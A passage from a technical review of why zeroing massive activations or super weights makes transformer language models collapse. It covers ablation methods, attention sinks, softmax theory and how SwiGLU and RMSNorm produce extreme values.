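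*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the whole vocabulary of several models. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations when they came first in the text. After the layer that creates these activations, different tokens with massive activations had vectors that pointed in almost exactly the same direction. The paper therefore calls massive activations implicit parameters, meaning they behave like learned weights even though the model recomputes them for each text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same stability in Qwen3-4B, which doesn't use a special start-of-text token.

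Attention then passes the constant on to other tokens. Let $C$ be the set of tokens with massive activations. The output of an attention head at any token splits into two sums:

$$\sum_{i \in C} \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} \alpha_i v_i$$

Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted the first sum for Llama-2-7B and found that it was nearly identical at every token that followed and very similar across prompts. It works like a bias, a fixed vector that the head adds to its output.

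If a researcher zeroes the massive activations, RMSNorm divides the first token's vector by a much smaller number. The vector's other entries grow, and later attention blocks receive keys and values unlike those in training. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the feed-forward output that creates the massive activations at the start token prevented attention sinks from forming at any depth. The constant therefore also seems to determine where attention goes.

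### How zeroing overstates what a component stores

Whether an experiment sets a value to zero or to its mean affects how we should read many other removal experiments. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from replacing an internal value with a constant. The replacement deletes whatever the value conveyed about the input, an effect called deletion. It can also mislead later layers by making one input look like another or by creating a combination of values that never occurred in training, an effect called spoofing.

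Every constant deletes the same information, so any difference in damage between two constants comes from spoofing. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the rise in loss when constant $a$ replaces the value, and let $a^*$ be the constant that does the least harm. Then

$$\Delta(a) = \Delta(a^*) + \big[\Delta(a) - \Delta(a^*)\big]$$

The part in brackets is entirely spoofing. The first part includes all of the deletion, and perhaps some spoofing that no constant can avoid. Setting the massive activations of Llama-2-13B to zero raises the loss by $\ln(5729/4.88) \approx 7.07$, while setting them to their mean raises it by about 0, so practically all of the damage from zeroing them is spoofing.

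Massive activations are an extreme case, but the problem is common. Li and Janson removed attention heads and feed-forward blocks from the smallest GPT-2, one at a time, on a task that requires the model to work out which of two named people received something. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Zero ablation therefore overstated the component's importance about ninefold, and mean ablation about threefold. This was one simple task in a small model, so the ratios may not carry over. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), submodels also needed more components to perform well when the method set the rest to zero instead of their mean.

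Zeroing is still the right way to test how much a model depends on something being present, but it is a poor way to test how much information that thing stores. The BERT experiments zeroed the outlier dimensions, so their results have the same ambiguity. BERT's outlier values vary with word frequency, so they are less likely to be pure constants. Setting each outlier dimension to its mean after every layer would show how much of the damage comes from losing that variation.

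### Models that tolerate the loss

Sun and colleagues ran both tests on only two language models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated them on 17 models with massive activations. Setting the massive activations to their mean left perplexity almost unchanged in all 17, but the effect of zeroing them varied greatly between models. The table gives WikiText perplexity for ten of them.

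| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
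| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The first four models collapse, the next two degrade badly, and the last four hardly change. A model can therefore have massive activations without depending on them, at least at the layer where they first appear.

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged. They noticed a weak tendency for the damage to be worst when the massive activations appear abruptly, stay flat and then disappear abruptly. In OPT and some other models, the activations instead build up over many layers. The later layers of these models may rebuild the constant after the experimenter removes it once, which could explain the pattern. Zeroing the same positions after every layer would test this.

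The study also found that leaving out the start-of-text token raised Gemma-7B's perplexity from 6.40 to 311 million, though Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B did just as well without it. Gemma-7B had no massive activations without the token, so a small change to the input had removed its constant. In Gemma-2-9B, leaving out the token raised perplexity from 6.38 to 122.60, but zeroing the massive activations raised it only to 7.09, so that model must depend on the token for something besides the massive activations.

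### Recovery with little training

If collapse removes a constant and leaves the model's knowledge in place, a small amount of training should repair the model. A recovery experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides some evidence. They zeroed the top-scoring 1% of Llama-2-7B's weights, then retrained the model on Chinese text only. The table shows perplexity in both languages during training.

| Chinese training samples | Chinese, zeroed weights free to change | English, free to change | Chinese, held at zero | English, held at zero |
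|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 254,772,480 | 4,244,070 | 254,772,480 | 4,244,070 |
| 2,000 | 6.1 | 14.4 | 674 | 158,431 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 15.9 | 117 | 175,567 |
| 50,000 | 6.2 | 31.6 | 9.1 | 12,455 |
| 200,000 | 5.6 | 449 | 6.2 | 5,302 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these weights encode a competence shared by all languages. But training on 2,000 Chinese samples can't have retaught the model English, so its knowledge of English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights. The training restored something that both languages need. This could be shared grammar, as the team believes, but the speed of the recovery suggests something simpler.

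Recovery was much slower when the zeroed weights had to stay at zero, as we would expect if the rest of the model had to find another way to supply what was missing. Part of the final English perplexity of 5,302 comes from the long training on Chinese, which makes any version of the model forget English. When the team zeroed and froze the least important 1% instead, English perplexity still reached 488 after 200,000 samples. The fair baseline for the 5,302 is therefore roughly 450 to 490.

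A much smaller repair worked on OLMo-1B. In an informal experiment, an independent researcher zeroed one of the model's two known super weights, which raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then froze the whole model and added a single trainable vector to the row of the down-projection that had contained the super weight. The vector was trained to make the damaged model's predictions match those of the intact model. After 400 training steps with two texts each, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, reversing about 93% of the rise in loss.

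The damaged model had placed Tokyo "in the ocean", and the repaired one placed it in Japan. The patch is very unlikely to have added knowledge of geography, because one row of a down-projection writes to only one position of the token vector. The patch could therefore only add one number per token in one early layer.

The patch did not just restore the lost weight. Its length was 3.01, while the entire original row had a length of 1.14, and a patch that only restored one entry could not be longer than the row itself. The patch also pointed in a quite different direction from the row, and keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model clearly worse. The model seems to need a suitable value at that position, which many combinations of weights can produce. The researcher did not report whether the massive activation had returned, which would have been a useful check.

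Shi and colleagues trained a model to work without the constant. They first took an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and blanked out the first token's input to every attention block after the layer where massive activations appear. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 64.4% to 37.9%, close to the 34% expected from guessing. When they kept the first token's input blank during instruction tuning, the model reached 62.2%. BERT had similarly recovered through fine-tuning with its outlier dimensions still at zero. A version of Qwen3-4B tuned on mathematics was much less sensitive, for no obvious reason. Blanking out its first token's input without retraining lowered its MATH-500 score only from 43.0% to 38.3%.

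### What a lost constant doesn't explain

The main difficulty with this explanation is that restoring the constant doesn't fully repair the model. After removing Llama-7B's super weight, Yu and colleagues restored the massive activation and recovered at most 42% of the lost accuracy. By contrast, when Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their mean, the model performed as well as before.

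The difference may come from the super weight's small contributions at other tokens, which only Sun and colleagues' experiment left in place. Those contributions might carry information about the text, or they might be constants too.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. Yona and colleagues' repair for the repeated-token failure held the neurons behind the massive activation at one fixed value at every token after the first, and test scores hardly changed. The OLMo patch doesn't settle the question, because it could write a different number at each token. A better test would be to remove a super weight, then set the affected position to one average value at the first token and another at all the rest. Full recovery would show that the super weight had supplied only constants.

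The explanation also doesn't cover every collapse. Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring rows and columns from the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-2-13B but spared positions 2100 and 4743, where the model's massive activations occur. Removing one other position raised perplexity only to 11, but removing five raised it to 591 and removing ten to about 514,000. These cuts removed far more than a single super weight, and the team did not try setting the affected values to their mean. So some of the damage may also be spoofing, but none of it can come from directly deleting the weights at those two positions.

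Losing a constant is as serious as losing knowledge for users of a deployed model, because the model is useless until someone repairs it. But a known constant is easier to monitor than knowledge. The largest massive activation in Llama-2-13B varies by only about 1%, so an operator could compare it with its usual value on every request and reload the weights when it is wrong. This check would miss any bit error that creates a new huge value elsewhere.

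## The explanation that attention heads need a place for unused attention

Collapse may remove a constant that the model learned during training. The most fully developed explanation for why models learn one starts with the softmax function, which makes each head's attention weights sum to one. A head therefore can't attend to nothing when a token needs no update. It can get almost the same result by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which would explain attention sinks. To give that token nearly all its attention, the head needs large differences between attention scores, and very large internal values are one way to produce them. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) made this argument in *Quantizable Transformers* to explain why transformers develop the outliers that make them hard to quantize.

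### From a sum of one to a huge value

Suppose a head should leave the current token unchanged in a text of 1,000 tokens. One of them, the sink, has a score that is higher by $g$ than the scores of the other 999, which are all equal. The sink's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + 999}$$

To reach 99.9%, $e^g$ has to be 999 × 999, or about a million, so $g$ is 13.8.

| Attention on the sink | Score gap $g$ |
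|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 9.1 |
| 99% | 11.5 |
| 99.9% | 13.8 |
| 99.99% | 16.1 |

Each tenfold cut in the leftover attention adds about 2.3 to the gap, and a share of exactly 100% would require an infinite gap. BERT-base's heads divide the product of query and key by 8 to get the score, so a share of 99.9% requires the products to differ by about 110.

Normalization makes such differences harder to produce because it caps the size of any single entry. In a vector of 768 entries where all but one have size 1, RMSNorm without its learned scaling factors turns a remaining entry of 10 into about 9.4. An entry of 50 becomes about 24, an entry of 100 becomes about 27, and no entry can exceed 27.7, the square root of 768, after normalization. An earlier feed-forward block therefore has to write a very large value at one position to make it stand out strongly after normalization.

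Bondarenko and colleagues add that softmax never outputs an exact zero, so training always pushes slightly toward widening the gap. Outliers should therefore keep growing throughout training. This is consistent with Puccetti and colleagues' tests of BERT-base checkpoints, where dependence on the outliers increased for about a million steps, but it doesn't explain why that dependence later eased.

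The explanation is weakest where it links score gaps to large values, because a model can also widen the gap through its query and key matrices. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) construct examples of both methods in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token has a huge vector in the residual stream but unusually small keys. It attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. The large value may help to create that fixed direction, but it doesn't make the key large.

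### Separators in BERT and background in images

Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and ran MNLI's validation examples through it to see where outliers occur. They recorded every value in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. These outliers appeared in only a few dimensions, and more than 97% of them were at separators, full stops and commas.

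Dimension 180 had the most outliers in both layers. The team matched it to the third attention head, because each of the 12 heads handles 64 consecutive features. This match is questionable, since every head applies its own matrices to the whole token vector, but the third head's behavior does fit the argument. In some texts it gave almost all its attention to separators and punctuation, whose value vectors were small, so it added almost nothing. In others it gave part of its attention to ordinary tokens and updated only some tokens.

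Removing dimensions 308 and 381 cripples BERT-base. In an example from Puccetti and colleagues, it also made layer 10 lose its attention to markers and punctuation. This example links the two dimensions to the explanation better than the evidence above, which isn't directly about them.

Bondarenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, which divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Most outliers in the output of layer 11 were at uninformative patches, such as background. The first head of layer 12 gave most of its attention to the same patches, whose value vectors were smaller than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT. The evidence is less direct for OPT, a family of GPT-style models. When the team trained a small OPT model with attention that can output zero, its outliers shrank, as also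 happened with BERT and the vision transformer.

Some heads in larger language models switch between working and doing nothing. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a first-layer head in Gemma-7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. Similarly, a head in Llama-2-7B is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

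### When sinks form in training

Gu and colleagues found that sinks form during pre-training, but only once a model has trained effectively on enough data. Low learning rates make them weaker. Changing the training data or the loss function can move the sink away from the first position. Sinks did not form in models of up to a billion parameters when the team used a kind of attention whose weights need not sum to one.

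Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, encourages sinks. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, offer a plausible reason. A head could also avoid mixing tokens by having each token attend to itself, but this usually takes larger weights. In a simplified case with $n$ tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular, the penalty on the query and key matrices is

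$$\text{sink: } \kappa\sqrt{n} \qquad \text{self-attention: } \kappa n$$

where $\kappa$ sets the size of the score gap. For 1,000 tokens, the sink is about 32 times cheaper. Self-attention does occur in real models, though rarely in some of them. The share of heads that put at least 40% of their attention on the current token was 9.5% in Gemma-7B and 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B.

A working sink seems to solve the problem almost completely. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) trained models of 10 to 350 million parameters with a built-in way for heads to do nothing, and this lowered perplexity by only about 0.5% to 2%. The softmax rule therefore does a model little harm during training, even if losing the sink afterwards is disastrous.

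### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help the model as a whole by limiting how much attention mixes information between tokens. Many rounds of mixing can make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a nearly empty first token mixes in very little, so sinks should help most in deep models and long texts, where there is more mixing.

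They support this with a bound on how strongly token $i$'s initial vector can affect token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers:

$$C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

A path is any route by which information can pass from token to token, one step per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention along one step, summed over the heads, plus a term for the residual stream when the information stays at the same token. $C$ limits how much each layer can magnify a change. If heads give 80% of their attention to the first token, the other tokens share only 20%, so every path between ordinary tokens carries less. But the bound treats the attention weights as fixed, and the factor $C^L$ can make it very loose, so it suggests a benefit but doesn't measure its size.

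The bound predicts more sinks in larger models, and Barbero and colleagues found them in the Llama-3.1 family:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads giving the first token over 80% of attention on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens at 5 billion. Sinks hardly formed with texts of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer texts, while the models' validation losses were similar. Both trends fit the over-mixing account, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that models with more heads or trained on longer texts have more heads that aren't useful at a given token.

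Their most direct test is hard to interpret. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma-7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much more when they left out the start token, and the attention patterns became smoother. But Owen and colleagues found that Gemma-7B collapses without that token, so the test compares a working model with a collapsed one. The extra spreading could be a cause or a result of the collapse.

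Súkeník and colleagues tested the underlying assumption that spreading attention more evenly makes token vectors more similar. They showed that this is not always true, because the residual stream and the value and output matrices can counteract the mixing. But when they replaced Llama-3-8B's attention patterns with uniform ones, the token vectors did become considerably more similar, and the same happened in three other models. About half of the heads met a mathematical condition under which spreading attention increases similarity, and few met the condition for the opposite effect.

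*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens. When massive activations were entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector brought the attention sink back. A sink therefore needs a value vector that adds little to the attention output, and a massive activation is only one way to produce it.

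### Proofs that some tasks require a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention can't solve a certain task without a sink. Each text in the task begins with a start token, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output zero at every token except the trigger, where it must output the average of all the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger.

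The main idea needs only a text with a start token followed by an ordinary token $x$. The start token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector has to be close to zero. Let $V$ be the combined value and output matrix, and $\alpha$ the attention that $x$ gives itself. Since the output at $x$ must also be zero,

$$\alpha V x \approx 0$$

Either $\alpha$ or $Vx$ must then be close to zero. At least for most tokens, $Vx$ can't be, because the average at a later trigger may have to include $x$. So $\alpha$ is close to zero, and nearly all the attention goes to the start token. Adding more tokens to a text can only lower the existing softmax weights, so the argument also holds for longer texts.

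For a single attention layer, the theorem covers every position except the trigger. As the model's worst error approaches zero, the attention on the start token at those positions approaches 100%. For several layers, it guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one or more positions. The proof assumes that:

- the model has one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks, normalization or residual stream;
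- the tokens' contents are independent random numbers from a continuous distribution;
- the error is small on every possible input, not just on average.

Ran-Milo also trained small models with several heads and residual connections. Every head of a two-layer model formed a strong sink, but some heads of a four-layer model did not. Replacing softmax with a function that can output all zeros lets attention solve the same task exactly without a sink.

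Súkeník and colleagues object that the proof requires any two tokens that can occur together to also be able to occur in positions 2 and 3, which isn't true of real text. Their own proof takes position into account and covers heads that, at each token, either add nothing or copy an earlier token. They assume that the start token's value vector is zero and that the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs. They also assume that the token vectors in each text are either linearly independent or all lie on one side of some plane through the origin.

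Under these conditions, a token that needs no update has to give all its attention to the start token. This is because the values of several tokens can't cancel out, and a token's own value can't be zero, since a later token may need to copy it. The geometric assumption seems realistic because in the middle layers of GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, the start token's vector never pointed even partly in the same direction as another token's.

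Both proofs concern heads that must output exactly zero, so neither rules out self-attention in a head that can tolerate a small update. Neither proof covers massive activations. The contents of Ran-Milo's training tokens were numbers between −1 and 1, and the models still gave the start token almost all their attention, so a sink can form without any huge input. Sun and colleagues found something similar in full language models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, where changing the pre-norm design separated sinks from massive activations.

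### Sinks that add something

Fesser and colleagues distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from "broadcast" sinks, which have value vectors of ordinary size and add nearly the same vector to every token. They found both kinds in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, with the do-nothing sinks mostly in the early and middle layers and the broadcast sinks in deeper ones.

Zeroing the value vector of a broadcast sink changed the model's final vectors substantially, but replacing it with the same sink's value vector from another image changed them much less. These sinks therefore add largely the same thing for every image, much like the constant that Sun and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B. A model could fail because it lost such a constant, even if all its do-nothing heads still worked.

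*Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks as more active, marking the tokens that attend to them with a shared vector. Later layers could use these marks to separate the examples in a prompt. The paper also shows that removing half of Phi-3-medium's weights with standard pruning methods can destroy a sink in one of its late layers. Wanda and SparseGPT usually do only moderate damage when they remove half of a model's weights, so losing a few sinks probably isn't enough to make a model collapse.

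### What should happen when the critical weight goes

If heads use the sink to avoid adding anything to the residual stream, removing a super weight should shift their attention from the first token back to the ordinary ones. The heads should then add a blend of irrelevant values. In the 1,000-token example, the ordinary tokens' share of attention would rise from 0.1% to as much as 100%, making the head's output up to 1,000 times larger. Nearly half of Llama-3.1-8B's heads attend mainly to the first token, so the combined noise could be severe.

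Nobody seems to have measured this whole sequence. In the closest test in a language model, Su and colleagues skipped Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts, which cut attention to the first token by about 90%. The freed attention must have gone to other tokens. For example, if a head's attention to the first token fell from 80% to 8%, the other tokens' share would rise from 20% to 92%. But the team didn't measure the heads' resulting outputs, or whether those outputs caused the repetitive answers.

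Barbero and colleagues saw a similar loss of sinks when they removed the start token from the input of small models trained with it always in first place. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, and perplexity rose from about 15 to about 1,900. Models trained without a fixed start token formed a sink at whatever token came first, and their perplexity was nearly the same with or without a start token.

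Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks directly in vision transformers. Zeroing the value vector of a do-nothing sink had little effect on the model's final vectors, as we would expect if that value vector was already close to zero. Blocking attention to the sink, or giving it an ordinary value vector, changed the final vectors much more. This is good evidence that such heads disrupt the model when they lose a sink with a near-zero value vector. However, the team measured changes in vectors, not wrong answers, and didn't remove any critical weights.

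The main evidence against the predicted sequence is that attention sinks persisted after Yu and colleagues removed super weights. The explanation could still hold if heads kept attending to the sink token but its value vector was no longer close to zero. Removing Llama-7B's super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%. If that activation dominated the first token's vector, RMSNorm would make the vector's other entries up to four times larger, and the token's value vector could grow with them. Heads would then output noise even though their attention patterns looked normal.

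To test this, researchers could measure the size of each head's output before and after removing a super weight, then switch off the heads that had been doing nothing before the removal. Switching them off should be fairly harmless by itself, since *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many sink heads look expendable even in models that need their start token. If noise from those heads causes the collapse, switching them off should restore much of the lost performance.

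Even a positive result would not explain why models differ. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that blocking the strongest sinks does little harm to diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in hidden tokens throughout a text. OPT-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B barely change when their massive activations are set to zero, and Falcon-7B degrades but doesn't collapse when it loses its first tokens. All of these models use softmax attention, so the rule that attention weights sum to one can't be enough to make a model collapse.

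## The explanation from feed-forward layers, normalization and the optimizer

Softmax attention may explain why sinks form, but a sink doesn't require an internal value in the thousands. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues argue that these massive activations are a by-product of how pre-norm transformers are built and trained. A few early feed-forward blocks strongly amplify one direction, the residual stream carries the result through the model, and normalization turns it into a nearly constant vector. Other researchers attribute the concentration of massive activations in one or two positions to Adam, the usual training algorithm.

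Removing a constant that arose as a by-product can still break later layers if they have adapted to it, even if a differently designed model would never have produced the constant.

### The life cycle of a massive activation

Sun and colleagues traced the sudden rise, long plateau and late fall of massive activations to particular blocks in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values. The plateau follows from the pre-norm design, in which the stream after $n$ blocks is a plain sum:

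$$x_{n+1} = x_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(\mathrm{Norm}(x_j))$$

Nothing in this sum shrinks an earlier contribution, so a later block can remove a value only by adding its negative. At the affected positions, most blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already there. Then one or a few late blocks add values of about the same size as the existing ones, with the opposite sign.

The table counts two blocks per layer, so odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

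| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that add the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every block that adds a spike is a feed-forward block, and in both Llama-2 models that block also contains the super weight. But attention blocks help cancel the spikes later. Shi and colleagues also saw massive activations reappear at the first token in the last two layers, but did not explain why.

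*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the residual stream by removing the residual connections. Spikes still formed in early layers but mostly stopped spreading to later ones.

### A feed-forward block that squares its input

The feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models use a design called SwiGLU. Let $h$ be the normalized vector that enters the block. The block multiplies it by two matrices, combines the results entry by entry (written $\odot$), and applies the down-projection:

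$$f(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For large positive $z$, SiLU changes almost nothing; an input of 5 gives 4.97. Sun and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through Llama-2-7B and found that, at tokens with massive activations, SiLU left the vector's direction and length nearly unchanged. We can therefore drop it. With $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the $i$-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and $w_{ki}$ for an entry of the down-projection, the output at position $k$ is

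$$f(h)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^\top S_k h$$

where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Any such expression can be rewritten as a sum of squares, $\sum_m \lambda_m (s_m \cdot h)^2$, in which the $s_m$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. At most positions, no $\lambda_m$ stands out. At the spike positions, one of them is far larger than the rest, which leaves

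$$f(h)_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of positions. (Sun and colleagues fold the learned scaling factors into the matrices that follow.) If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, then $s \cdot h = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, so

$$f(h)_k \approx \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The paper's last line has $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ instead, which doesn't follow from the line before it and is presumably a misprint.

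Each hidden vector in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, so $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096 for a vector pointing in a random direction, and the output averages about $\lambda$. For a vector that points exactly along $s$, the output is 4,096$\lambda$. The same weights can therefore give most tokens an ordinary value and one token a value thousands of times larger. The largest massive activation in this model averages about 2,557, which a $\lambda$ of about 0.62 would produce with perfect alignment.

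The formula also explains some regularities in these values. The squared term is never negative, so the sign of a massive activation depends only on $\lambda$. Sun and colleagues found that all the spike positions have nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. Under this account, the ratio of about −1.7 between Llama-2-7B's two main values is the ratio of their $\lambda$s.

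The large $\lambda$s come from a few unusually large entries $w_{ki}$ for which the rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in nearly the same direction, so one super weight can control most of a spike. SwiGLU makes this amplification easy but isn't essential to it, since models that Sun and colleagues trained with other feed-forward designs also developed spikes.

### Why the first token triggers it

An amplifier does nothing unless its input lines up with $s$. Because the first token can attend only to itself in these models, the whole attention block reduces to a single matrix multiplication there:

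$$\sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V\, h = M h$$

The matrix $M$ is the same for every prompt, and later text cannot affect the result. Each token after the first receives a mixture that depends on the words before it. This fits the vocabulary test by Sun and colleagues, in which nearly every token developed massive activations when it came first but rarely did elsewhere. The exceptions at the first position were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

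A fixed matrix alone can't explain this, because different words have different input vectors. To turn nearly all of them toward $s$, the early layers must respond mainly to something that most embeddings have in common. The exceptions fit this idea, since a barely trained embedding might lack the common part. But the paper doesn't identify that part.

Full stops and line breaks reach the amplifier in a similar way. Their embeddings align closely with RMSNorm's learned scaling factors, so they are unusually large after normalization. In many early-layer heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, almost as if each were the first token in the sequence.

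### The single-layer account

Shi and colleagues reached a similar explanation in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. They traced the spike in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where it appeared for prompts ranging from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. Attention sinks became prominent in the next layer.

They put more emphasis on the learned scaling factors in the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block. At layer 7, the first token's vector is concentrated at positions with large factors, so it leaves the RMSNorm much larger than the other tokens' vectors. The two papers mostly describe the same computation, because Sun and colleagues had folded these factors into the matrices. Because the normalized vector enters the feed-forward formula twice, doubling the relevant factors would roughly quadruple the spike.

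Shi and colleagues then removed each part separately. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the first token's values still became large in the middle layers but shrank in deeper ones. Another part of the model must also be able to start a spike, so the paper's claim that massive activations arise only in this layer is too strong.

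The location is also less clear in some other models. Shi and colleagues identified layer 6 as the critical layer in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, whereas Yona and colleagues traced the spike in Llama-3-8B to neurons in layer 1, counting from zero. These models are closely related, so the two teams were probably measuring different stages of the spike's growth.

### A disputed trigger and weak correction

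*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) tested the amplifier account on three Llama-style models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters and on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model, massive positions did have larger $\lambda$s, and a single $\lambda$ dominated more strongly than at other positions. But the team found no clear common trigger. The typical cosine similarity between the trigger directions of different massive positions was 0.53, compared with 0.46 for other positions. This finding, if right, would undermine the account's explanation for why massive positions spike together.

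The disagreement may come from the definitions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted a position as massive if it ever exceeded five times the median, so their ten positions probably include many ordinary outliers. They also averaged the similarity over all layers, while Sun and colleagues' claim concerns only the few blocks that create or cancel the spikes. A fair test would compare only the most extreme positions in those blocks.

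Their main question was why no later block corrects the spike before the end of the model. They found that later blocks have smaller weights for reading the massive positions but can write to them as freely as to any others. A block that responds weakly to a value has little basis for cancelling it. They call this "read-blindness" and score it by

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is the squared size of the weights that read a position, relative to the average position. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and total blindness would score 1. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the matrices that compute value vectors scored 0.75. This makes $r$ one third, so these weights are still about 58% of the typical size, and each position's score comes from the layer where it was highest. "Blindness" is therefore an exaggeration. A very large input can still have a strong effect through somewhat smaller weights.

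The read weights began to differ after about 2,300 training steps, and the amplifier became distinctive only after about 4,500. The authors acknowledge that this order doesn't show that one change caused the other.

### How normalization spreads the damage

An example shows what happens to the first token when its massive activations disappear. Suppose its vector has 4,096 entries, with two spikes of 2,600 and 1,500 and 0.2 everywhere else. These values are roughly the sizes found in Llama-2-7B, and the example ignores RMSNorm's learned factors. RMSNorm divides every entry by about 46.9 when the spikes are present, much as in the earlier calculation for Llama-2-7B, but by only about 0.2 when they are set to zero.

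| | Spikes after RMSNorm | Other entries after RMSNorm | Other entries' share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes present | 55 and 32 | 0.004 | 0.002% |
| Spikes zeroed | 0 and 0 | 1.0 | 100% |

The other entries, which differ between words, become about 235 times larger, although nobody changed them directly. Suppose two words have the same spikes but each of their other entries is randomly 0.2 or −0.2. With the spikes, the cosine similarity of their normalized vectors is above 0.9999, so later layers receive almost the same vector for both words. Removing the spikes brings the similarity close to zero.

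Removing the spikes therefore replaces a constant with the content of one particular word. The residual stream carries this altered vector forward, and each later block normalizes it again. In Llama-2-7B, 29 attention blocks lie between the block that adds the spikes and the one that cancels them, and each computes the first token's key and value from the altered vector. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations normally vary along only one or two dimensions, which helps heads distinguish these tokens from the rest. Without the spikes, the first token's key and value both depend on the word, and any head that still attends to that token adds the word's content to later tokens.

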